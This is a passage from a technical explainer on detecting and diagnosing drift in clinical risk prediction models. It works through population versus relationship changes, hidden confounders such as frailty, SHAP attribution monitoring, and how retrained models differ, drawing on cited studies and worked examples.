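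A single association can be misleading. In the first period, patients diagnosed with high blood pressure had 15% lower odds of death than other patients, but in the next period they had higher odds. The disease is unlikely to have changed that much. But the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, and Liberski and colleagues think a recorded diagnosis had earlier been a sign that a patient was in better condition and under active treatment.

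They also trained a model on the first four periods and tested it on the last. It still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.795, but predicted a death rate of 44.4% when the true rate was 40.5%. These figures allow a rough version of the two-term equation, with death itself in place of the loss:

- death rate in the first four periods: 44.15%
- death rate predicted for the last period's patients, at the old risks: 44.4%
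- death rate observed in the last period: 40.5%

The change in recorded patient mix accounts for a rise of about 0.25 percentage points, and the change in the relationship between patient characteristics and outcomes accounts for a fall of 3.9. These figures use the model's predictions as estimates of the old risks, but the difference between them is large enough to remain despite some error in those predictions.

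*Validation of prediction models* reports a similar pattern for death within one year, across two phases of a study. The crude odds of death were less than 5% lower in the second phase, but 11% lower after adjustment for the patients' predicted risk. So the patients in the second phase were probably slightly sicker, which hid part of the improvement. The effects of ten of the 11 predictors did not change significantly. The effect of cirrhosis did (P = 0.027), but this is weak evidence when there are 11 tests.

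Liberski and colleagues warn against concluding that care in Silesia had improved, since patients with the same recorded characteristics may have been less ill in ways the registry didn't capture.

### Frailty that nobody recorded

The two-group example shows why this warning is hard to answer. Suppose half of the older patients are frail, with a 30% risk of death, and the other half are not, with a 10% risk. Their average risk is 20%, which is what the model predicts. The model's inputs do not include frailty. The group's risk could fall to 12% in two ways.

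| Older patients | Frail share | Risk if frail | Risk if not frail | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Fewer frail patients | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Better treatment | 50% | 18% | 6% | 12% |

In the second row, perhaps a new home-care service looks after frail people who would once have come to hospital, and nobody's risk has changed. In the third row, treatment has cut everyone's risk by two-fifths. The hospital's data would have the same ages and death rates in both cases, so every method in this section would give the same answer, and a larger sample wouldn't help tell them apart.

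If frailty were recorded, the equation would distinguish a fall in the number of frail patients from better treatment. The model would still use only age, but x would include frailty when calculating the terms. With fewer frail patients, the population term would be −0.0015 and the relationship term would be zero. With better treatment, the terms would be +0.0225 and −0.0240, as before. Whether a change counts as a relationship change depends on the columns available, as with diabetes earlier and education in the census data.

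Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call a change in a hidden common cause "confounder drift". In their example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as before at each level of severity. If severity is unrecorded, observational data alone cannot establish that this has happened. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* adds that a changed mechanism or a change in which patients enter the data can produce the same statistical pattern as a hidden common cause, though each needs a different correction.

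### What could settle the question

The most direct solution is to measure frailty in a sample of patients. If doctors' notes describe it, reviewers could read the notes of 50 older patients from each period. A fall in the frail share from 50% to 10% would be almost five times the standard error of the difference, so even this small sample would probably reveal it. The reviewers would need to judge frailty by the same standard in both periods, preferably without knowing which period a patient came from.

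A proxy, a column that imperfectly reflects the hidden characteristic, can also help. Suppose 80% of frail older patients use a walking aid and 10% of the others do. At the start, 45% of the group would use one. That share would drop to 17% if there were fewer frail patients and stay at 45% if treatment had improved. This works only if staff still record walking aids the same way.

Ji and colleagues used similar reasoning on their insurance claims. In 2020, claims for diabetes and high blood pressure decreased, but prescriptions for drugs that mainly treat those conditions increased. They concluded that the diseases were probably as common as before and that patients were making fewer routine visits.

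*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) studies a hidden subgroup that influences all the recorded data, so that neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) stays constant when the subgroup's size changes. It proves that an analyst can still find the best predictor for the new data without new outcomes, provided the old data include proxies and "concepts", which are intermediate facts that link the inputs to the outcome. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) adds that every hidden group in the new data must also have existed in the old data, and notes that concepts may be unavailable in practice.

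These proofs assume that only the hidden group's size has changed. A hospital that already knew it had fewer frail patients could use them to correct the predictions, but they can't rule out better treatment.

Knowing how care changed can supply the missing evidence. If one ward adopted the new treatment a year before the others, and deaths fell first in that ward, the treatment becomes the more likely explanation. This inference depends on the assumption that the ward's patients didn't become less frail in the same year, which the hospital would have to justify from what it knows about admissions.

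### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

The causes call for different repairs, and sometimes for none.

| What the hospital finds | Repair it supports |
| --- | --- |
| More high-risk patients, with correct predictions in each group | None to the model |
| Growth in a group that the model already predicted badly | Refit with more weight on that group |
| Patients unlike any in the old data | Collect their outcomes, then refit |
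| The same patients and measurements, with new risks | Recalibrate or refit on recent outcomes |
| A column extracted or measured differently | Correct the column before changing the model |
| A change in an unrecorded characteristic | Record it and refit |

Lowering the prediction for older patients from 20% to 12% makes it correct on average for now, whether they are less frail or better treated. But if the home-care service closes and frail patients return, the group's risk goes back to 20% and the repaired model's prediction is 8 percentage points too low. A model that included frailty would have correctly predicted 30% for frail patients and 10% for the others throughout. If treatment was the cause, recording frailty would not have prevented the error, and the hospital would have needed recent outcomes to learn the new risks.

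## What attributions reveal about a fixed model

A fixed model's function stays the same, so it cannot begin to rely on different inputs, even when its predictions get worse. Its attributions can still change, and several monitoring methods use them to look for drift.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which compares one patient's prediction with the average prediction for a reference sample of patients, usually drawn from the training data, and divides the difference among the inputs.

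Let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in the set S have this patient's values and all other inputs have values from the reference sample. If S is empty, v(S) is the reference average. If S contains every input, v(S) is the patient's own prediction. Adding the inputs one at a time leads from the average to the prediction, but the effect of each input can depend on which ones came before it. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order:

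attribution of input j = average of [v(S with j) − v(S)], over all orders of adding the inputs.

Zhang and colleagues used the same averaging to divide a change in performance among its causes. Here the averaging divides a single prediction, and the attributions always add up to that prediction minus the reference average.

For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the order makes no difference. Suppose the log-odds are b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and m_j is the mean of input j in the reference sample. Before the analyst adds input j, it contributes w_j · m_j on average. Afterwards it contributes w_j · x_j. So

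attribution of input j = w_j · (x_j − m_j).

Lundberg and Lee give b as the starting value in this case, but the attributions add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the reference average, b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ….

SHAP has a marginal and a conditional version. The marginal version fills in missing inputs from the reference sample without regard to the known ones. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent.

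The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP affects monitoring. Suppose a model gives creatinine a weight of 1 and ignores urea, another blood test of kidney function. Both tests are standardized, and their correlation is 0.6. Marginal SHAP gives urea an attribution of zero. Conditional SHAP gives it 0.3 for each standard deviation above its mean, because a high urea result suggests a high creatinine result. If the correlation later falls to 0.2 and the analyst updates the reference sample, urea's conditional attribution falls to 0.1 per standard deviation, although the model never used urea. The examples below use marginal SHAP.

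### The reference sample

Suppose a model's coefficient for age is 0.04 log-odds per year and the mean age in the reference sample is 60. A 70-year-old has an age attribution of 0.04 · 10 = 0.40 log-odds. If the mean age of the hospital's patients rises from 60 to 65, the mean attribution of age rises from 0 to 0.04 · 5 = 0.20. The coefficient is still 0.04, so the rise comes from the change in patients, although someone looking at a chart of attributions might conclude that the model now relies more on age.

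If the analyst replaces the reference sample with current patients, the rise disappears because the mean of x_j − m_j is zero again. The 70-year-old's attribution falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the reference average rises by 0.20, so the predicted risk stays the same.

The example with two age groups shows what happens to the usual summaries. Attributions are in percentage points of risk.

| | At the start | After the mix moves, old reference | After the mix moves, new reference | After the older group's risk falls, old reference |
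| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference average | 9.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Attribution, younger | −4.5 | −4.5 | −7.5 | −4.5 |
| Attribution, older | +10.5 | +10.5 | +7.5 | +10.5 |
| Mean attribution | 0 | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Mean size, ignoring sign | 6.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Updating the reference sample returns the mean attribution to zero, but the mean size stays at 7.5. Mean size depends on how much the patients differ, and a ward split 50/50 is more varied than one split 70/30. Most monitoring systems track mean size, so a new reference sample doesn't always remove the effect of a population change.

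The last column is the same as the second. The better treatment lowered the older group's true risk from 20% to 12%, but the calculation doesn't use outcomes, so every attribution is unchanged. This holds for any model, because attributions depend on the function, the patient's row and the reference sample, and a pure relationship change alters none of them.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows why the reference sample matters. An attribution against a sample is the average of the attributions against each patient in it. For example, an older patient's age adds 15 points compared with a younger patient and none compared with another older patient. The average is therefore 10.5 points when 70% of the reference sample is younger and 7.5 when 50% is.

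*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) therefore recommends choosing the reference sample to fit the question. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk is above the ward's current average needs recent patients as the reference. An analyst looking for drift since deployment needs a fixed sample from the training period, because a reference that is updated as the patients change hides part of the drift. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice as unimportant as long as the reference data resemble the training data, but under drift, recent data may not.

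### Weighting a change by its effect on predictions

Unlike the population stability index, attributions depend on whether the model uses a column. In a linear model, if the mean of column j rises by d, its mean attribution rises by w_j · d, so even a large shift has little effect when w_j is close to zero.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, uses to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. In mid-2023, Clalit's input monitoring detected a shift in lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme released by damaged tissue. Analysts ran the model on past data with and without correcting the enzyme values. They estimated that after 18 months the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by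 more than one percentage point for about 1%.

The shift was real, but it hardly changed the prediction for at least nine in ten patients. According to the paper, the same change in a more important input could have had a larger effect. Clalit didn't need attributions to measure the effect, because running the model twice gave it directly in units of risk. This works only when analysts know what the corrected values should be.

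### Emergency admissions in Southampton

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tracked a model's attributions in an emergency department through the start of the pandemic. They used 82,402 adult attendances at Southampton General Hospital, England, between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained a boosted-tree model on 40,309 of these to predict at triage whether the patient would be admitted. Its AUROC was 0.856 on the 37,367 later attendances that preceded the first national lockdown and 0.826 on the 4,726 during it.

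For each attendance, the researchers divided the size of each attribution by the sum of their sizes, then averaged these shares by week. Around the start of the pandemic, the shares for respiration rate, means of arrival and "triage discriminator" (a more detailed category of complaint) rose, while those for the two main complaint columns and the number of existing illnesses fell.

These changes had several causes. The patient population changed because fewer people walked in with minor injuries. Measurement also changed, because staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients and the complaint list had no entry for COVID-19 at first, which made vague entries such as "unwell adult" more common. The attributions reflected all of these changes together, and the researchers identified the causes from ordinary charts of arrivals, recording rates and complaint categories.

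An input's share can also rise only because another input's attribution falls. Suppose three inputs each have an attribution of 0.4, so that each has a share of 33%. If staff start recording one of them vaguely and its attribution falls to 0.1, the shares of the other two rise to 44% although their attributions are still 0.4. This cannot fully explain the Southampton result, because the average size of the unnormalized attributions for respiration rate and means of arrival also rose.

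A fixed model's attributions change only if the patients who arrive have different inputs, so a change in the admission rate alone can't affect them. Duckworth and colleagues, however, normalized attributions because they expected them to grow with the admission rate.

#### Which kind of drift caused the loss?

The researchers could not easily tell why the AUROC fell. The patients might have become more like those for whom the model had always done badly, or the link between records and admission might have changed. They list their inability to formally detect concept drift as a limitation.

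Elsewhere in the paper, however, they propose a rule for telling the two apart. They argue that if performance falls while attributions stay stable, the relationship between inputs and outcomes must have changed.

The rule fails when a model ignores a column that matters. In the earlier diabetes example, patients with diabetes became a larger share of those with a predicted risk of 10%, so that prediction became too low even though no patient's risk had changed. If the model doesn't use the diabetes column, its attribution is always zero, so performance falls while every attribution stays the same. This counts as a population change because the table records diabetes. To rule it out, a hospital would have to show that the whole distribution of inputs was stable, which it cannot do with attributions.

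### A classifier that compares attributions

Weekly averages discard most of the information in a set of attributions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) compares the full distributions instead. Its detector trains a classifier, usually logistic regression, to distinguish old attributions from new ones, as the earlier classifier did with records. The old attributions come from a held-back sample from the training period. If the classifier's AUROC is well above 0.5, its coefficients indicate which inputs' attributions have moved. In the two-group example, the attribution takes one value for younger patients and another for older ones, so the AUROC is 0.60, the same as for a classifier that uses age group directly.

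Mougan and colleagues show that if the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of attributions must change too, because each patient's attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant. But the attributions can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. For example, if patients become younger but have worse laboratory results, lower attributions for age can offset higher ones for the tests. Both changes are then visible in the attributions but not in the predicted risks.

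A test on the inputs could also detect both changes. When the model and the reference sample are fixed, attributions are calculated from the inputs alone, so they can't contain information about the patients that the inputs lack. Attributions can only help by putting the inputs' information in a form that a simple test can use.

#### Where the detector did better

In one experiment, the researchers generated three inputs and an outcome equal to X₁ · X₂ + X₃. They raised the correlation between X₁ and X₂ from 0 towards 1 without changing the distribution of either input. In another, they trained an income model on white Americans and gradually added people from a group absent from the training data. The table shows how closely each method's signal followed the size of the shift, where 1 is a perfect match.

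| Method | Rising correlation | Rising share of a new group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of inputs by attribution | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The KS test examined one column at a time, so it could not detect a changed correlation. The attributions reflected the change because the model multiplies the two inputs. When both inputs have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated in the reference sample, SHAP gives each input half of the product x₁ · x₂. For standardized inputs, the mean of that product equals their correlation, so each mean attribution rises from zero to half the new correlation. Logistic regression easily detects this difference in means.

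The same classifier would have trouble with the raw inputs because their means had not changed. If Mougan and colleagues also used logistic regression on the inputs, the low score of 0.18 was almost inevitable, and boosted trees might have done much better. The comparison with predictions is more informative, and there the advantage was small, 0.99 against 0.97.

The detector also did not flag a shift in a column unrelated to the outcome, although a test on inputs did. This would mean fewer false alarms for a hospital. But the detector would also miss the growth in diabetes described above, which matters because a column that the model does not use can still be informative about risk.

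For the new group, attributions did no better than the KS test on inputs. In its discussion, the paper says its method detects such shifts better than the best alternatives, but it also describes the difference from the KS test as statistically insignificant.

#### The same shift, different alarms

The researchers also tested the detector across both time and place. They trained models on 2014 census survey data from California, then applied the detector to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. For the model predicting whether income exceeded $50,000, California's 2018 attributions were closest to those from 2014. Puerto Rico's differed most, mainly because of place of birth. For the model predicting whether commutes exceeded 20 minutes, the attributions for Kansas differed most.

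The result therefore depends on the model and the detector as well as the population. Across different combinations of models and classifiers tested on the same kind of shift in income data, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. A hospital that replaced its model or its detector would need a new alarm threshold.

Mougan and colleagues state that the method cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes without outcome data, or predict how much performance will fall. It measures how much the inputs' contributions to the fixed model's predictions have changed.

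### Stable rankings while performance falls

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that attributions can look stable while a model gets much worse. They used artificial data and four real, non-clinical sources: a US survey of consumer spending, court records, loan applications and crime rates in US communities. They trained random forests and boosted trees, then altered the test inputs but not the outcomes. They ranked the inputs by mean attribution size before and after the change.

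One alteration added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The other multiplied each column by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down. For the spending survey, models from 2017–2019 were also tested on unaltered data from 2020.

| Data and model | Change to inputs | AUROC | Top three inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, random forest | Gaussian noise | 0.947 → 0.846 | Same order |
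| Spending, boosted trees | Rescaling | 0.854 → 0.795 | Same order |
| Spending, random forest | Rescaling | 0.870 → 0.866 | New order |
| Crime rates, random forest | Rescaling | 0.902 → 0.811 | Two replaced |
| Spending in 2020, random forest | None added | 0.859 → 0.845 | Same order |
| Spending in 2020, boosted trees | None added | 0.856 → 0.829 | New order |

The first two rows support the warning that a stable ranking doesn't mean a model still works. The third row shows the opposite error, where the ranking changed but performance hardly fell. In the fourth, the ranking changed and performance fell a lot. The two results from 2020, the only ones with natural drift, conflict with each other.

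Zafar and colleagues describe the alterations as covariate drift, but the alterations change both P(X) and P(Y|X). Each person's outcome still corresponds to their original values, so people with the same recorded values can have a different risk after the alteration. This is a measurement change, like a laboratory instrument starting to give noisy readings.

Noise can leave the ranking of inputs by attribution unchanged. Suppose a model is a weighted sum of inputs that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Adding independent noise with the same standard deviation increases the mean attribution size of every input by about 41%. The order stays the same, even though the noise makes it harder to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A monitor that tracked the sizes would raise an alarm immediately. In Mougan and colleagues' tests, ranking inputs by attribution was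 likewise among the less reliable methods. The FMMO findings are therefore stronger evidence against rankings than against attributions in general.

TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, calculates its values exactly from the trees, as Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Zafar and colleagues instead write that it alters the data around each case and fits a simple model there, which is how LIME, another attribution method, works.

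Some of the stable rankings were also appropriate. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the spending data, the random forest's AUROC remained at 0.870 and its top five inputs kept their order. A classifier that compared old and new inputs raised an alarm for every batch. The attributions missed the change in the data, but they were more useful than the classifier for a hospital that wants to know whether predictions have become worse.

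The court data show a more serious gap. After strong changes to the age and race columns, the false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in what the researchers call the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age was not among the top five inputs before or after the changes, so a report limited to those inputs would have omitted it.

FMMO combines several signals, including attributions and confidence-based performance estimation, and raises an alarm if any of them changes. It raised an alarm in all 22 experiments, including one in which the AUROC did not change. Every experiment included drift, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of alarm fatigue.

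### Do attributions change before performance does?

When only the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, a fixed model's attributions stay the same, so they cannot reveal this drift before predictions deteriorate. Some researchers nevertheless claim that attributions can give early warning of drift. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, cites earlier work as having used importance changes to detect concept drift before it led to errors.

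In *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI*, Hemachandran and Vijay Anand (2026) divided records of simulated attacks on a computer network into ten windows and introduced a sudden drift in window 5. They write that "explanation drift precedes performance drift by two windows", because attributions had shifted by window 3 and accuracy fell visibly only in window 5.

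But the drift began in window 5, so it cannot have changed the attributions in window 3. That earlier change could have been chance or ordinary variation in the network data. The experiment may also have been confused with the paper's gradual-drift experiment, which begins in window 3. The paper gives no estimate of how much attributions vary between windows without drift, which readers would need to judge any early signal.

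Accuracy began falling before window 5. The random forest fell from 99.22% in window 1 to 99.01%, 98.54% and 97.81% in the next three. The researchers' adaptive model lost 0.08 percentage points between windows 4 and 5, the same as between windows 2 and 3. On these figures, performance was already falling when the supposed early warning appeared.

The paper quantifies two attribution changes, a 47% rise for one input and a 23% fall for another. Both occurred after window 5, and both came from models that the researchers had retrained for each window, so the function itself had changed. These changes therefore do not support an early-warning claim for a fixed clinical model.

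Attributions can still be useful because they are available when a patient arrives, while a 30-day outcome takes a month. A hospital can therefore notice a new mix of patients before it can measure any loss in performance. In Southampton, patients' behaviour changed in early March 2020, before the weekly AUROC had fallen significantly. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that tracking attributions could trigger retraining before serious harm occurs. However, weekly AUROCs are noisy enough to hide the start of a fall of 0.03, and charts of arrivals and vital signs showed the same changes. Tests on the inputs can also be run before outcomes are known.

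### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

Once outcomes are known, SHAP can divide a model's loss, rather than its prediction, among the inputs. The calculation is the same, except that v(S) is now the average loss. A negative attribution means that using the patient's own value for that input reduced the loss.

This version does respond to a relationship change. Take the older patients in the two-group example, with the original 70/30 reference sample. Using their age means predicting 20%. Without it, the prediction is 5% seven times in ten and 20% otherwise. When the true risk is p, the expected attribution of age to the Brier loss is

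0.7 · [(0.20 − p)² − (0.05 − p)²].

At the original risk of 20%, the attribution of age to the loss is −0.016, so using age improves the predictions. At the new risk of 12%, it is +0.001, because a prediction of 20% is slightly further from the true risk than a prediction of 5%. The attribution of age to the prediction is +10.5 points in both cases. Both predictions are compared with the same outcome, so the part of the Brier loss due to chance cancels. This makes the attribution to the loss easier to interpret than the total loss, which fell when the model became wrong.

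Lundberg and colleagues tested the method on 147,000 hospital procedures between 2012 and 2016. They trained a boosted-tree model on the first year of data to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, then simulated its use over the next three years.

To imitate a software error, they swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the records. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the loss attribution for room 6 changed clearly when it began. They also found a spike in the loss attribution for general anaesthesia and traced it to a temporary, previously unnoticed fault in how the hospital had configured its record system.

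In the third case, the change was gradual. A column for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first reduced the model's error, but over the following years it became less useful and eventually increased the error. The researchers found that the duration of ablation, a procedure to treat the condition, had changed with new technology and staffing. This is a relationship change because patients with the same recorded diagnosis now spent a different amount of time in the room.

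Loss attributions like these are more useful to a hospital than attributions of predictions, because they connect a particular column to worse performance. But they require outcomes, so they are delayed as much as any other outcome monitor. They can also change when the patient mix does, and a misrecorded room looks much like a real change in how long operations take there. Lundberg and colleagues found the causes by investigating the hospital's records and practices.

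### Interpreting a changed attribution

If a hospital keeps the model, the reference sample and the SHAP software fixed, a given row always gets the same attributions, apart from sampling error in approximate methods. With marginal SHAP, a lasting change in the distribution of attributions therefore means that the inputs have changed in a way that affects how the model computes its predictions.

A change in a feature's mean attribution doesn't establish whether the patients or the measurements changed. T-MACS, a decision aid for suspected heart attacks, adds 0.089 to the log-odds for each unit of troponin, so if the average reading rises by 10 units, troponin's mean attribution rises by 0.89. The rise is the same whether more patients have damaged hearts or a new assay reads too high on the same blood. The model may be working correctly if the patients changed, but the hospital needs to correct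 the readings if the assay is the cause.

A changed attribution also doesn't show whether the predictions are wrong. In the two-group example, the mean attribution of age rose by three points when the share of older patients rose, but every prediction was still correct. Sarpong and Commey add that most attributions describe associations, so a larger one doesn't mean that the input has a stronger effect on patients' health.

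Different attribution methods can disagree widely about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. A hospital that changed methods between two reports could easily mistake the difference for drift. To guard against this, it can store the reference sample and a few hundred test rows, then recalculate their attributions before each report. If the attributions have changed by more than sampling error, someone has changed the model, the reference sample or the software, and the hospital should find out which before it looks for a cause in its patients.

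## What changes when a model is retrained

A hospital that retrains its model every year may compare last year's model on last year's patients with this year's model on this year's patients. Both the model and the patients change in that comparison, so you can't tell from it which caused a difference in the results. For instance, if the average attribution of age rises, the new model may rely more on age, or only the patient mix may have changed, as it did at first in the two-group example.

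### Running both models on both sets of patients

Running each model on each set of patients separates population change from model change. In the example, the older group's risk later falls to 12%, and a model retrained on the new patients predicts 5% for younger patients and 12% for older ones. The table gives the mean predicted risk.

| | Old patients (30% older) | New patients (50% older) |
| --- | --- | --- |
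| Old model | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| New model | 7.1% | 8.5% |

The yearly comparison shows a fall of one point, from 9.5% to 8.5%. The full table shows two larger changes that nearly cancel. The top row keeps the model fixed, and there the new inputs raise the mean by 3 points. The right-hand column keeps the patients fixed, and there the new model lowers the mean by 4 points. If M(f, P) is the average for model f on patients P, with 0 for old and 1 for new, then

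M(f₁, P₁) − M(f₀, P₀) = [M(f₀, P₁) − M(f₀, P₀)] + [M(f₁, P₁) − M(f₀, P₁)].

On the old cohort, the new model lowers the mean by only 2.4 points. The difference between −4.0 and −2.4 is an interaction of −1.6. It arises because the new model's predictions are 8 points lower for older patients only, and their share is 20 points higher in the new cohort (0.2 · 8 = 1.6). An analyst should report the interaction separately or state whether the calculation changed the patients or the model first, as when dividing a change in loss.

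The cells can also hold a performance measure if the hospital knows the outcomes. The difference along the top row is then the fall in the old model's performance, and the difference down the right-hand column is staleness.

Averages can hide a model change. If a new version raises one group's predictions by 4 points and lowers those of an equally large group by 4, the column average doesn't change. It is safer to take the difference between the two versions' predictions for each patient and average the sizes of those differences. In the example, this gives 2.4 points for the old patients and 4.0 for the new ones.

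To fill in the table, the hospital needs patients from both periods who were not in either model's training data, because a flexible model performs unusually well on the data it was trained on. Attributions must also use the same reference sample in all four cells. Both models must be able to run on both sets of records. If the record system has changed, someone has to map the columns in both directions, or two of the cells will measure the mismatch between the systems.

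### How much retrained models differ without drift

Retraining produces a somewhat different model even if nothing in the hospital has changed, because it uses different patients. Suppose two models are trained on separate samples of 1,000 patients from the same period, with 300 older patients in each. Their risk estimates for older patients would differ with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and a gap of at least 8 points would occur by chance only about once in 70 times. With 100 patients in each sample, the standard deviation would be 10 points, and a gap of 8 would be little evidence of a real change.

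A hospital has only one set of records from each period, but it can imitate repeated sampling with the bootstrap, which *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes. The analyst draws patients at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, then repeats the entire development process on it, including any selection of inputs. The analyst does this for many samples. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* recommends plotting each patient's predictions from all these models against the original prediction, with a range that covers the middle 95%.

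That range shows how much one model might have varied because of sampling. An update involves two models, each with its own sampling error, so it is fairer to measure how much pairs of bootstrap models differ from each other, using samples as large as the real training sets. If the old and new versions differ no more than these pairs do, the hospital has no evidence that the retrained model learned anything new.

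Neural networks add another source of variation because their training starts from random weights. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, trained the same networks repeatedly on the same health records. Overall performance stayed stable, but results for individual patients could differ significantly. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) separates the two sources by changing the training sample in one set of runs and only the random seed in another. In simulated data and the GUSTO-I clinical dataset, individual predictions varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression. When the training sample changed, the variation was smaller with 5,000 patients than with 500.

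*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses "churn" for the difference in individual predictions before and after an update, and "multiplicity" for disagreement among models that perform equally well on average. A hospital needs to compare the two because churn suggests drift only if it exceeds the multiplicity expected from retraining on data from one period.

#### Pairs of patients who change places

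*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a measure of agreement between versions of a model that ranks patients. The measure, rank-based compatibility, uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. Of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly, it is the share that the new model also ranks correctly.

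Two models can have the same AUROC and still rank many pairs differently. If both have an AUROC of 0.85, each ranks 85% of pairs correctly and 15% incorrectly. The new model's errors could all fall on pairs that the old model ranked correctly, in which case 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of those pairs would flip.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, measured flips in 78,475 emergency visits to one US hospital between 2020 and 2022. They trained an original model on a small random sample of patients and an updated one on a larger sample from the same years, so drift cannot explain the differences. Among patients without a particular kind of extra data, such as laboratory results, ordinary retraining of a logistic regression flipped between 3.5% and 6.0% of pairs, depending on the outcome and the inputs. Retraining boosted trees flipped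 8.7%. A hospital that finds 5% of pairs flipped after a year should therefore not assume that its patients or their risks have changed.

In another version, run in time order, retraining flipped only 1.3% of pairs. That figure can't be compared with the others to measure drift, because the retrained model's data included the old model's training visits, which makes the two models more alike, and because the test period had only five critically ill patients without laboratory results.

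### Inputs that exchange weights

Retraining can change a model's weights and attributions much more than its predictions. Suppose a table has two standardized kidney markers with a correlation of 0.99. Last year's model gave each a weight of 0.5, and this year's gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The average size of the first marker's attribution doubles from 0.40 to 0.80 log-odds, while the second marker's falls from 0.40 to zero. On an importance chart, the model seems to have stopped using the second marker, but the two versions' predictions typically differ by only 0.07 log-odds, or about one percentage point for a patient with a 20% risk. If the markers were exact copies, the predictions would be identical.

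Such exchanges happen easily because both sets of weights fit the data almost equally well, so a few patients can determine which set the model learns. Adding the two markers' attributions before comparing versions removes most of the false alarm, since the combined attribution has an average size of 0.80 in both years. The exchange can still affect predictions later. If the laboratory changes the first marker's assay and the new assay reads one standard deviation too high, the old model's predictions rise by 0.5 log-odds and the new model's by 1.

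Adding an input also changes the weights of the others. When Siddappa and colleagues added laboratory results to a model of hospital admission, the standardized weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41 at one hospital and from 0.60 to 0.44 at a second. Again the data came from the same years, so the link between age and admission had not weakened. The researchers suggest that the laboratory results carried part of the information that age had carried before.

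This disadvantaged patients who had not yet had laboratory tests. Staff might use such a model to review the fifth of visits with the highest predicted risks. After ordinary retraining, that list included 18.8% of the untested patients who were later admitted. After the update with laboratory results, it included only 4.2%, although it caught more admitted patients overall (38.4% compared with 35.9%). Most of the loss came from the model learning that untested patients tend to have lower risks. This was true on average, and calibration among untested patients improved, but learning it also moved the sick ones down the list.

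Counting flips among untested patients would have missed part of the problem. In one variant, the researchers froze the original model and let the laboratory results add to its score, so the untested patients stayed in the same order relative to one another. The list still included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were admitted, because tested patients had moved ahead of them. Giving the untested group its own alert threshold restored the figure to 18.7%, and the list still included 38.1% of all admitted patients. A hospital comparing two versions on the same patients should therefore look separately at those who lack the new input.

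### Monthly importance in UK heart surgery

A large study of UK heart surgery shows how hard it is to interpret changes in feature importance when the model and the patients change at the same time. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used data on 227,087 operations performed at 42 hospitals between 2012 and March 2019. The in-hospital death rate was 2.76%. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them, unchanged, on the following 27 months.

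All five models lost performance. According to the fitted trend lines, the AUROC of the XGBoost model started at 0.843 and fell by about 0.018 over the test period, while the neural network's started at 0.831 and fell by about 0.038. The paper also finds that the established score, EuroSCORE II, did far worse than the new models, but its figures conflict. It reports a Brier loss of 0.186 for EuroSCORE II, but the average and spread of the scores it lists imply a loss of about 0.024, the same as for the best new models.

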